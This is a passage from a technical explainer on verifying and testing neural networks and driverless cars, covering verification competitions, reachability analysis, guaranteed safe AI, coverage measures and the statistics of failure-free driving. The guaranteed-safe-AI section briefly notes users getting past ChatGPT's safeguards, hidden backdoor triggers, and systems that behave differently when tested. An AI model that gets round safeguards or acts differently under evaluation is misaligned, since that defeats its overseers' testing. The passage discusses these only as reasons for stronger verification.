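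The main track has grown from 16 sets of problems, the number that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, gave for the previous year, to 24. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of its 3,373 problems, or 94 per cent. However, 1,080 of these problems concern tiny sentence classifiers. Without them the figure is 91 per cent. The results vary widely between sets (parameters are the numbers that a network learns in training):

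| Type of network | Parameters | Inputs | Problems | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 61.5% |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 | 100% |

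The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many as the vision transformers, but some of its problems allow only one pixel to change. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. The percentages also depend on how the problems were chosen, since the transformer and CIFAR-100 sets exclude problems that a simple method could solve. For the traffic signs, all 36 results were counterexamples, so no tool proved any property.

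Another tool, ACT, answered "proved" on all 200 transformer problems. This is weak evidence that it is better than α,β-CROWN, because the proposers had also removed most problems with counterexamples. A faulty tool that always answered "proved" would have scored about as well. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other sets of problems.

A developer trained six image classifiers to resist small changes in their input and tried to verify each on 10,000 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. One of them, which sorts photographs into ten classes, classified 84 per cent of the original images correctly. For 66 per cent of the images, the tool could also prove that the answer stayed correct when every colour value changed by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. A network of the same design, trained for changes of up to 8 steps, classified only 57 per cent of the original images correctly,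 and the tool could prove that the answer stayed correct under those larger changes for 35 per cent. A developer who wants a proof against larger changes may therefore have to accept a network that makes more mistakes on ordinary images.

### A network in a loop with a physical system

A proof that a controller keeps a vehicle safe has to cover the vehicle's motion as well as the controller's network. Reachability analysis does this one step at a time. It starts with a set of possible states and bounds the commands the network could give in any of them. It then uses a model of the vehicle to compute a new set containing every state the vehicle could reach by the time of the next command. The analysis repeats these steps for the required period. If none of the sets includes an unsafe state, the system is safe for that period, at least in the model.

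*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which four tools attempted 12 such problems. In one, a car in front brakes suddenly, and a network with five layers of 20 units sets the following car's acceleration every tenth of a second. The gap must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the following car travels in 1.4 seconds. The analysis covers 5 seconds, or 50 control steps, for every starting gap between 79 and 100 metres and every starting speed within small ranges.

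Errors in the calculated bounds can build up quickly over so many steps. Suppose a car starts up to 1 metre from the centre of its lane, and the controller halves the offset at each step. After ten steps the car is within a millimetre of the centre. Now suppose a tool bounds the offset and the correction separately. The offset lies between −1 and 1 metre and the correction between −0.5 and 0.5, so the tool calculates that the new offset could be as large as 1.5 metres. The bound grows to 2.25 metres at the second step and 58 metres at the tenth, because the calculation leaves out the fact that the correction always opposes the offset. The bounds are sound, since they contain the true offset, but they are too wide to rule out a crash, even though one cannot happen.

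Better tools keep track of how the command depends on the state. CROWN-Reach, for example, combines straight-line bounds on the network with polynomial approximations of the vehicle's motion. It also splits the starting set into smaller pieces, which tightens the bounds but takes more computing. Some overestimation usually remains at each step and carries over into the next, so long periods and large starting sets are hard to verify. The *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) recorded that tools had become up to ten times faster on some problems in a year.

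Researchers can sometimes avoid following the system through time by training a network to describe a safe set, like those behind control barrier functions, and then verifying that the description is correct everywhere in the state space. VNN-COMP 2026 included 12 problems of this kind, for systems with two to six state variables. Three tools settled all of them, proving six and refuting six.

### Where a proof may not apply

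A requirement such as "recognises a pedestrian" has no obvious mathematical form, because nobody can write down which arrays of pixels show a pedestrian. Researchers usually verify local robustness instead, which means proving that no small change to the pixels of a particular image alters the network's answer. A network can be robust in this sense and still fail the original requirement, for example by overlooking the pedestrian in the original image and in every altered version. The proof also covers only the chosen images and small changes to them, so extending the result to other images requires a statistical argument.

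The changes that tools can handle may also be too small to matter on a road. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of the 100 problems in a VNN-COMP set that models a moving camera, but the camera shifts by only around a hundredth of a millimetre. A car at 50 km/h covers that distance in less than a millionth of a second.

Another approach uses a second network to define the set of images to be checked. In one VNN-COMP set, a generator draws a road scene from a requested distance to the vehicle ahead and four numbers that vary the surroundings. Another network estimates the distance from the picture, and the tools check that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. This is closer to what a driver-assistance engineer wants to know. α,β-CROWN proved 8 of the 21 properties and refuted 12. But each proof covers only pictures that the generator can draw, and real roads may look different.

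A model of the physical world can be wrong in the same way. Sasaki and colleagues include a problem based on VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu that advises pilots to climb or descend. The tools must prove that the two aircraft never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other, which is the question the 2017 study left open. But the model assumes that the other aircraft flies straight and level, so a proof would not hold if its pilot also climbed to avoid a collision. The tools can also introduce differences. One of the four, immrax, treats the network's commands as changing continuously, although the controllers in the original problems issue them at fixed intervals. A proof covers only its set of inputs, so it cannot make up for a situation that nobody listed.

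Computer arithmetic is a further source of error. Proofs normally assume exact real numbers, but networks run on hardware that rounds. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million, so subtracting 100 million then leaves 0. Doing the subtraction before adding 1 gives 1. The same network can therefore give slightly different outputs on two machines that add its terms in a different order. This rarely matters when the margin is wide, such as when the true maximum is 2 and the limit is 3, but when the margin is small, rounding can push the output past the limit.

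Rounding also affects the verification tools. Katz and colleagues monitored the accumulated error in Reluplex and reset the calculation when the error grew too large, but acknowledged that this did not guarantee a sound result. In earlier years, the VNN-COMP organisers accepted counterexamples that broke a constraint by up to a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could both count as correct. In 2026 they required inputs to meet the constraints exactly and ran every counterexample through one fixed version of the software. They acknowledge that the result for a borderline case still depends on that choice of software.

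Verification tools also contain ordinary bugs. Of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition, eight gave at least one answer that the organisers scored as incorrect. α,β-CROWN and another tool gave one each, while a new tool called Agate gave 955, which its developer blamed partly on a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. SobolBox looks for violations by sampling and reports that a property holds if its search suggests there are none. Its developer says such verdicts are not proofs, and two of its answers were wrong. Users can check a result by running several tools on the same problem, although tools that share methods or code could make the same mistake. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

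### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose applying this kind of reasoning to advanced AI systems. Theirs is a position paper by 17 researchers, one of whom, Clark Barrett, also worked on Reluplex. A guaranteed safe system, in their definition, has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, including every future effect that matters for safety.
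- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable, ideally after society has deliberated about the risks.
- A verifier produces a guarantee, open to audit, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee need not be absolute. It can be an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that becomes more accurate with more computation.

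Dalrymple and colleagues mainly argue that testing alone cannot support enough confidence in a powerful system. Testers may miss a dangerous behaviour. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone may also have planted a hidden trigger that is practically impossible to find without knowing it, or the system may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that careful testing can yield a numerical estimate of risk, but point out that the estimate depends on future conditions resembling those of the test. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later helped reduce failures to less than 0.4 per cent per decade.

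A proof also depends on assumptions. If the world model is wrong, the guarantee may be worthless, and modelling everything an AI system might affect is far harder than modelling the load on a bridge. The proposal is to make the world model cautious, so that it allows for more possibilities than will really occur, and to use several models where experts are unsure. But too much caution would make the system less useful. For example, a world model that allows for any possible response to advice would rule out almost any advice. Still, stating assumptions explicitly lets other people examine and challenge them.

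Writing the specification is just as difficult. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" and "cause" are hard to define formally. They suggest defining them for particular settings or using several specifications together. That seems workable for a drug pump or a power grid, where engineers can state limits on doses or voltages. It is much less clear how it would work for a general-purpose assistant that answers questions on any subject. Even for ACAS Xu, with five inputs and five possible answers, one of the ten properties turned out to forbid acceptable behaviour.

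A third objection is that the networks are too large to verify. The largest in VNN-COMP 2026 had 138 million parameters, and the tools proved only that small changes to particular images would not alter its answers. Sasaki and colleagues say that current methods cannot handle the very large networks in many real applications. This objection has less force because the guarantee can apply to the AI system together with the hardware and software around it. A verified monitor, as in the Simplex architecture, could provide the guarantee without any proof about the network, though the monitor would still need a world model and a specification good enough to identify unsafe commands.

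Of the three components, the verifier has the clearest record of progress since 2024. AI may speed this up. Two researchers used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming assistant, to build Vibecheck in two months, and the tool came second in VNN-COMP 2026. It settled 3,108 problems in the main track, and the organisers found no incorrect answers. But the competition supplied every network and specification, so its results provide little evidence about whether anyone can write an adequate specification or world model for a general-purpose system.

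## Describing the range of situations and measuring how much of it was tested

Proofs and tests cover only the situations that somebody has written down. For a driverless car, engineers first turn the operational design domain (ODD) into a catalogue of scenarios, then measure how much of the catalogue the tests cover. Their choices in these two steps can change the resulting percentage more than extra testing does.

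### From the domain to a catalogue

The draft UN rules for driverless cars, UN Regulation No. 185, have an annex on this step. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists a drafting paper from January 2026 that calls the method an "ODD-based Behavioural Competencies and Scenario Identification Approach". The manufacturer starts from the operational design domain (ODD), works out what the car must be able to do there, and identifies scenarios that test those abilities. If the domain includes daytime roadworks, the car has to follow a line of cones, merge with other traffic and give way to people on foot.

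Each ability then needs three kinds of scenario, according to *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a blog post by Foretellix, which sells coverage software. In a nominal scenario, the cones lead left and nothing else happens. In a critical one, a worker steps out and the car must act promptly to avoid or soften a crash. In a failure scenario, part of the car stops working, such as a camera that goes dark at the first cone.

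The German research project PEGASUS, which ran from 2016 to 2019 and focused on motorways, developed a checklist for describing such scenes. It has six layers: the road, fixed equipment such as signs and barriers, temporary changes to either, moving objects, weather and light, and digital information such as radio messages. Cones belong to the third layer, a worker to the fourth and dusk to the fifth. Engineers work through the layers to produce a functional scenario, then turn it into logical and concrete ones.

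The scenarios come from experts, crash records and recordings of ordinary driving. Expert lists tend to be simple. *Driving scenarios for safety demonstration of automated systems*, a French report, observes that the scenarios in the EU regulation mostly involve two actors, the automated vehicle and one other. The report adds vehicles that hide another road user or block the manoeuvre. The roadworks example needs such an addition, since the parked van matters only because it hides the worker behind it.

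Crash records show which combinations of conditions have hurt people. An annex to the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* uses national accident data to check the coverage of the framework's scenarios, with separate results for cyclists and pedestrians. But these records mostly describe human drivers' mistakes, and a computer may make different ones.

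Driving data also show how often each scenario occurs. *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (de Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work that estimated the expected number of encounters per hour from recordings, such as a set covering 6,000 km of public roads. A sample of that size can easily miss rare scenarios. A scenario that occurs at random, on average once every 10,000 km, has a 55 per cent chance of not appearing in 6,000 km.

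The team also has to decide where each range ends. UN rules on an earlier generation of automated driving require the car to avoid collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable" and preventable. One method that de Gelder and colleagues review fits a distribution to each parameter and treats the range containing 99 per cent of values as foreseeable. If a team does this separately for ten independent parameters, only about 90 per cent (0.99^10) of real scenarios fall inside all ten ranges. In practice, parameters are seldom independent. For example, drivers slow down in heavy rain.

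International standards cover parts of this work. ISO 34502 sets out a framework for scenario-based safety evaluation, but it applies only to limited-access highways and excludes misuse, cybersecurity and the user interface, according to BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems*. ISO 34504 provides tags for sorting scenarios. ISO 34505, published in 2025, covers evaluating scenarios and generating test cases from them.

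### What a coverage figure counts

Requirements coverage is the share of requirements that at least one test has checked. Code coverage is the share of the program's lines, branches or other elements that the tests have run. Both help testers find neglected parts of a system. For example, if no test has run the code that handles a radar failure, there is no test evidence that it works.

Aviation uses a stricter form of code coverage. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) for software whose failure could be catastrophic. The tests must make each decision in the program come out both ways and make each condition within it both true and false. They must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a program brakes if an object is ahead and the gap is closing, or if the radar has failed. Four tests are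 enough:

| Object ahead | Gap closing | Radar failed | Car brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The first two rows differ only in the object, the first and third only in the gap, and the last two only in the radar. Three conditions have eight combinations, so MC/DC halves the number of tests here. With ten conditions, it typically needs 11 tests instead of 1,024.

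A program can pass tests with full MC/DC and still lack a condition that it needs. Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015), in *Situation coverage*, imagine robot software that distinguishes dry, wet and icy weather. Testers who try all three may not notice that it can't handle snow sensibly. Requirements coverage would not reveal this either if nobody had written a requirement about snow. Alexander and colleagues call the explicit rationale for trusting MC/DC in a safety-critical role "extremely flimsy", but accept its use as one part of a broader effort.

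For scenarios, the simplest measure divides each parameter into bins and counts the bins that the tests have reached. The table of roadworks conditions had ten parameters with five values each, so there are 50 values to cover. Five tests can cover them all if the first test uses the first value in every row, the second uses the second value, and so on. At least one published measure for ODDs treats each continuous parameter separately in this way. The five tests would score 100% on it even if they never combined a low sun with wet markings.

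Combinatorial testing counts combinations of t values, called t-way combinations. For t = 2, the tests must include every pair of values for every two parameters. Any two rows of the roadworks table have 5 × 5 = 25 pairs, and each test contains only one of them, so covering every pair takes at least 25 tests. A suite of 25 tests can cover all the pairs for up to six five-valued parameters, but not for ten. An easy construction for ten takes 45 tests, and the smallest known suite has 36, according to tables compiled by the mathematician Charles Colbourn.

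| What the tests must include | Number to cover | Tests needed | Share that the 36 tests cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value | 50 | 5 | 100% |
| Every pair | 1,125 | Between 26 and 36 | 100% |
| Every triple | 15,000 | At least 125 | At most 29% |
| Every full combination | 9,765,625 | 9,765,625 | 0.0004% |

The same 36 tests can therefore score anywhere from 100 per cent to almost zero. The argument for testing only small combinations is that most software failures seem to need only a few conditions at once. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, studied failure reports for several kinds of software and found no failure that needed more than six conditions. That is encouraging for programs with a fixed list of settings, but it is weaker evidence about a car with continuous parameters and a neural network. Pairwise testing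 can already miss a crash that needs three conditions, such as a hidden worker, a low sun and wet markings.

Alexander and colleagues proposed measuring situation coverage, the share of a defined set of external situations that the tests have included. They distinguish a macro form, which looks at what is present in the test, from a micro form, which looks at what happens during it. A simulated road with a van and a worker on it counts towards macro coverage even if the worker never moves. The test would count towards micro coverage only if, for example, the worker stepped out while the car was close. Micro coverage is harder to arrange because testers control the start of a run but not everything that follows. It is also harder to achieve with a set of easy tests that each include one of the defined situations.

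According to de Gelder and colleagues, Alexander's group wanted a coverage measure to be a percentage and 100 per cent to be achievable in practice. Kilometres driven fail the first condition because there is no total to divide by. Another measure in the review by de Gelder and colleagues estimates the total space of scenarios from the rate at which new data fill it. It gives a percentage but reaches 100 only with infinite data.

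### Neuron coverage

A neural network runs the same arithmetic for every input, so it has few branches for code coverage to measure. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) proposed measuring neuron coverage instead, which is the share of a network's units whose output has exceeded a chosen threshold in at least one test. *DeepTest* (Tian, Pei and colleagues, 2018) applied this measure to networks that steer cars. It used coverage to guide the altering of road images with effects such as rain, fog and blur, and reported thousands of errors.

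Full neuron coverage can mean very little. In the two-unit network from the discussion of formal proofs, with a threshold of zero, the single input x1 = 1, x2 = 0 activates both units, so one test achieves 100 per cent coverage. An unexecuted branch of a program contains logic that no test has examined, but a neuron usually has no separate function, and the network's output depends on how all its units act together.

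Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested whether raising neuron coverage improves a test suite. They took algorithms that alter an input until the network gets it wrong, and added a term that rewarded activating more neurons. Test suites with higher coverage detected fewer defects, contained less natural inputs and were more biased towards particular answers. The experiment used only tests generated to raise coverage, so it does not rule out that neuron coverage is useful on ordinary recorded images. But generating tests was one of the main reasons for proposing the measure.

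Other researchers have tried to improve or replace neuron coverage. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2019), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing Using Surprise Adequacy*, compare a network's internal response to a test with its responses to the training data to identify unfamiliar inputs. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2023), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, accept that the older criteria correlate poorly with test suite quality. They measure the distribution of a whole layer's outputs and report that this follows test diversity much better. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, ignore the tested network's internals and measure how varied the test images are. In their experiments, one such measure was a much better guide to faults than the coverage criteria.

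The original measure has therefore performed poorly, and its successors remain research tools. De Gelder and colleagues describe another option for driving systems that make decisions with explicit rules and costs. It counts a setting in those rules as covered if changing it would have changed the outcome of a test, so the score is at least tied to the system's behaviour.

### How the bins change the score

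Suppose a team tests the car at 30, 50, 70, 90 and 110 km/h. If it divides the speed range into four bins of 20 km/h, the tests cover 100 per cent of the bins. The same five tests cover 31 per cent of the bins if each is 5 km/h wide, and 6 per cent if each is 1 km/h wide. The effect is larger when parameters are combined. Halving the width of every bin in a catalogue with ten parameters produces 1,024 times as many combinations, so the 100,000 tests that covered 1 per cent of the roadworks set would cover at most 0.001 per cent of the finer one.

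Alexander and colleagues explain that any such grouping relies on a uniformity hypothesis, the assumption that the robot behaves, or at least fails, in the same way throughout a group. A car that copes at 70 and 90 km/h but fails at 83 km/h violates this hypothesis. Evidence for it could come from past accidents with similar systems or from a general model of how such robots work. Testers can also plant faults in the software and count how many the test suite finds, although this is better at showing that a measure is poor than at confirming that it is good.

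Speed bins of equal width may not be equally demanding either. At a braking rate of 4 m/s², going from 30 to 50 km/h adds 15 metres to the car's stopping distance, while going from 90 to 110 km/h adds 39. An engineer who cares about stopping might therefore use narrower bins at high speeds. Suitable bin boundaries are much less obvious for light or the state of the road markings.

Manufacturers will have to defend such choices. In the clauses of Regulation No. 185 that Foretellix quotes, the safety case must explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage". Those clauses set no figure, so a manufacturer with coarse bins could report a higher score than a more careful competitor. Assessors will need to check the bins as well as the percentage. Official guidance might help, but UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) is still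 a draft. The UN vehicle forum could adopt it in March 2027, but the regulation may enter into force before then.

The clauses Foretellix quotes do not support its further claim that distance driven does not count as evidence under the regulation. Under those clauses, assessors are to consider the combined coverage of virtual, track and real-world tests.

### Why full coverage does not give the risk

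For continuous parameters, the failure probability per scenario is an integral over the whole space D of scenarios:

θ = ∫_D f(x) p(x) dx

As in the earlier sum over separate scenarios, f(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, but p(x) is now a probability density. If engineers divide D into regions, this becomes

θ = θ₁P₁ + θ₂P₂ + … + θₙPₙ

where Pᵢ is the share of real scenarios that fall in region i and θᵢ is the failure probability within that region. A coverage figure records which regions the tests have visited. It contains neither the θs nor the Ps, so nobody can calculate the risk from it.

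In an invented example, a catalogue has two regions, roadworks by day and roadworks at night. Daytime makes up 99 per cent of real scenarios, and the engineers divided it into 10 cells. Night makes up 1 per cent, but they divided it into 90 cells because of the different kinds of lamps and glare. The software has one fault that causes a failure in 1 in 200 daytime scenarios and another that causes a failure in 1 in 10 night scenarios, both spread evenly over their cells. The overall failure probability is 0.99 × 0.005 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00595.

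Two teams run 1,000 tests each and repair any fault they find. One runs ten tests in every cell, while the other divides its tests between day and night in proportion to real traffic.

| | Ten tests per cell | In proportion to traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Tests by day / at night | 100 / 900 | 990 / 10 |
| Cells covered | 100% | At most 20% |
| Chance of missing the daytime fault | 61% | 0.7% |
| Chance of missing the night fault | Almost zero | 35% |
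| Average failure probability after repair | 0.0030 | 0.0004 |

The team with full coverage leaves about eight times as much risk as the other team. It concentrated its tests on the night because the catalogue divided the night into more cells than the day. But if the daytime fault did not exist, the ranking would reverse, because the team with full coverage would almost certainly find the night fault and the other team would miss it about one time in three.

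*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* generalises this point. If a single fault has probability q of causing a failure in a random scenario, t random tests followed by a repair leave an average failure probability of q(1 − q)^t. If a tester instead runs tᵢ tests in each region i, each with probability dᵢ of revealing the fault, the average is q∏ᵢ(1 − dᵢ)^tᵢ, where the product covers all regions. The model assumes that a repair removes the whole fault and introduces no new one.

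When a fault is equally easy to find in every region, the chosen scenarios do better than ordinary traffic only if they reveal it more often. When the fault lies in one region, the result depends on how common that region is in traffic. A tester who divides the budget equally among 100 regions gives each 1 per cent of the tests. That is ten times as many as random driving would give the faulty region if it makes up 0.1 per cent of traffic, but only a tenth as many if it makes up 10 per cent.

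The paper also draws on Edward Adams's research at IBM. Adams found that more than 60 per cent of the faults in large software systems were "5,000-year bugs", each of which caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of normal operation. Repairing a thousand of them prevents as many failures as repairing one five-year bug.

Defenders of scenario-based testing can answer part of this criticism well by pointing out that a bug each car meets once in 5,000 years would appear about 20 times a year in a fleet of 100,000 cars. That matters a great deal if it kills someone each time. An assessor could count only deaths as failures, but random driving would then have to encounter even rarer events. De Gelder and colleagues estimate that statistical evidence of safety would require driving on the order of billions of kilometres.

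Random sampling depends on the operational profile, and the 2025 critique concedes that this profile changes as new roads and roadworks appear. Counting the situations tested does not require this profile, and it can reveal gaps such as a lack of tests at night.

Alexander and colleagues add that anyone who calls a set of tests adequate is already claiming that it covered enough situations, so it is better to state that claim openly and let others check it. They do not propose relying on situation coverage alone. Their arguments justify using coverage to find gaps in a test programme, but not treating a score of 100 per cent as an estimate of risk.

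A team can use its catalogue for both purposes if it estimates θᵢ for each region and weights it by Pᵢ. Within each region, the tests have to sample situations as often as they occur in real traffic, or the team has to correct for the difference. The team also needs enough tests in each region to estimate a small θᵢ, and good data on how common each region is. Carmakers often have only rough figures for how common a region is. ISO 26262, the standard for hazards from malfunctions in cars, sorts driving situations into exposure classes that differ by a factor of ten from one to the next, so a weight taken from those classes could be several times too high or too low.

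## How much failure-free operation supports a safety claim

Tests drawn at random from the operational profile can be used to estimate how often a system fails. A safety-critical system will often pass all of these tests. Dividing zero failures by the number of trials then gives an estimated failure probability of zero, which is not credible. It is more useful to calculate how high the failure probability could be before a run with no failures becomes unlikely.

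### Three divided by p

Let p be the failure probability in one trial, where a trial may be a scenario, an hour of operation or a mile of driving. If the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Suppose a regulator wants any system with a failure probability of p or more to have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. The number of trials must then satisfy

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

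Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is −2.996, and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small, n is about 3/p. For a failure probability of 1 in 1,000, the exact minimum is 2,995 trials. If the system completes them all without failure, the results support the claim "below 1 in 1,000" with 95 per cent confidence. For 99 per cent confidence, n is about 4.6/p.

The same claim needs about 4.7/p trials if one failure occurs and 6.3/p if two occur. The testers have to choose their rule beforehand. If they plan 3/p trials but extend the test to 4.7/p whenever they see a single failure, a system at the limit has a 7.6 per cent chance of passing instead of 5 per cent.

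### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation regulators want a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to have a probability of about 10^−9 per flight hour or less. Demonstrating this by operation alone would take 3 × 10^9 hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running continuously would need about 340 years, and the software would have to stay unchanged throughout.

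Two papers from 1993 examined whether anything could reduce the testing required. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered running several separately written programs and comparing their outputs. If two programs fail independently, each once in 100,000 hours, both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But experiments had found that separate teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Showing that failures are independent to the precision needed would take as much testing as measuring the system's reliability directly. Butler and Finelli also rejected reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling failure rate of a program as its faults are fixed, because these also need too much testing.

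Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini used Bayesian statistics in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* to show that someone with no prior opinion, who watches a system run for t hours without a failure, should give it only about an even chance of running for another t hours without one. Combining test results with other evidence, such as the quality of the development process, supports stronger claims, but they concluded that these still fall short of ultrahigh dependability. Aviation authorities rely on the development and verification work that standards such as DO-178C require for software, and do not ask for a statistical demonstration of its reliability.

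### Miles without a death

Cars have a less extreme target. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, starts from the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/p rule, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars averaging 25 mph around the clock would take about 12.5 years.

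The study also worked out the distance needed to estimate the rate precisely, and to show an improvement over human drivers:

| Goal, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than this, with no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
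| Show that a car 20% better than human drivers is better, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The distance in the last row is so long because the test must distinguish between two similar numbers of deaths. Over 11.3 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the better cars about 99, and chance alone shifts such counts by about ten. For an improvement of 5 per cent, the required distance rises to 215 billion miles.

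The 275 million miles is a minimum, and a good car could easily fail to cover it without a death. The chance of covering that distance without a death is only 5 per cent for a car exactly as safe as human drivers, 22 per cent for one twice as safe and 74 per cent for one ten times as safe.

The death rate for human drivers is also uncertain. Kalra and Paddock treat it as a known constant, but they point out that it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because vehicles improved. A driverless car that beats the rate at the start of a 12-year test may not beat it at the end. Allowing for this uncertainty would lengthen the test further.

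They concluded that developers cannot establish safety before release by test-driving alone. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) added that it may be impossible to gauge safety accurately until a great many of the vehicles are on the road. Responses to this problem include staged release, accelerated simulation, and taking into account what engineers already know about the car.

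### Conservative Bayesian inference

Before a car goes onto public roads, engineers have reviewed its design, verified some of its parts and run it in simulation. Bayesian inference can take account of this work. It starts with a prior distribution, which assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. But few people can honestly state a complete prior, and when a test produces no failures, the details of the prior strongly affect the result. A seemingly neutral uniform prior, which treats every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely, assumes a 99 per cent chance that the car kills someone more than once every hundred miles. With this prior, the test requires almost exactly the same 275 million miles.

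Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, avoid inventing such details. In their method, conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence can support and then assumes the worst about everything else:

1. The assessor states a partial belief. In the example, the assessor is 90 per cent confident that the death rate is at most ε = 1.09 × 10^−10 per mile, a hundredth of the human rate. The assessor doesn't say how the 90 per cent is spread below ε or how the other 10 per cent is spread above it.
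2. The method finds the worst prior that fits this belief. The claim to be shown is that the rate is no higher than the human rate, p = 1.09 × 10^−8. The worst prior puts the whole 90 per cent exactly at ε, because among the rates up to ε that one makes a clean record least likely. It puts the remaining 10 per cent just above p, where the claim is false but a clean record is still as likely as possible.
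3. The assessor updates this prior. The chance of n miles without a death is about e^(−εn) at the first point and e^(−pn) at the second, so the confidence in the claim is 0.9e^(−εn) / (0.9e^(−εn) + 0.1e^(−pn)).
4. Setting this to 0.95 and solving gives n = ln(19/9) / (p − ε), or about 69 million miles.

Every other prior that fits the 90 per cent belief gives at least 95 per cent confidence after those 69 million miles. The result depends heavily on the initial confidence, as the same formula shows:

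| Prior confidence that the rate is at most ε | Miles without a death for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

In the 90 per cent case, 69 million miles of driving only about double the odds in favour of the claim, from 9:1 to 19:1.

"95 per cent confidence" also means something different in the two methods. Classical confidence describes the test. A car at least as dangerous as human drivers would get through 275 million miles without a death at most 5 per cent of the time. Bayesian confidence is a probability about this particular car, given the driving record and the prior belief. A car exactly as dangerous as human drivers would get through 69 million miles without a death 47 per cent of the time, so the shorter test would often miss it. Anyone who rejects the 90 per cent prior belief therefore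 has no reason to accept the 95 per cent confidence that depends on it.

The conservative Bayesian claim loses its advantage after a death. One death raises its requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, while the classical requirement rises from 275 million to about 435 million. The Bayesian requirement rises so much because the assessor's belief covers every rate up to ε, including the lowest possible rate, which Zhao and colleagues set at 10^−15 per mile to allow for failures such as a burst tyre. If the car were that safe, a death would be almost impossible, so in the worst case a single death is strong evidence that the car is not one of the safe ones.

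No amount of driving can support a claim of a rate below ε, because the assessor stated no belief about lower rates. For claims just above ε, the method requires more miles without a death than the classical one does. A claim of 1.2 × 10^−10 deaths per mile would need about 68 billion such miles, compared with 25 billion by the 3/p rule.

### What could justify the 90 per cent

Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior confidence on a simple safety subsystem, such as a monitor that can stop the car, which engineers can verify without relying on machine learning. The starting figure would be the fraction of similar systems, among those that passed similar verification, that turned out after long use to have no dangerous faults. The assessor would then reduce this figure to allow for doubts about the data, and could raise it again after failure-free simulation if the simulator is trustworthy.

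This approach is reasonable for nuclear protection systems, which have a long history of similar designs, but it is much harder to apply to a driverless car. The belief concerns a rate of about one death in 9 billion miles, and confirming that even one earlier system achieved this rate would take about 27 billion miles without a death. Someone could also be 90 per cent sure that a monitor's code is correct and still doubt that the whole car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, because the monitor also depends on its sensors and its specification.

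The method is easier to justify when the target is modest. For a farm vehicle in a fenced field, the goal might be one failure in 10,000 miles and the claim one in 1,000. With 90 per cent prior confidence in the goal, supporting the claim takes about 830 failure-free miles instead of about 3,000. Evidence from comparable machines could plausibly support that prior confidence.

### Failures that come in clusters

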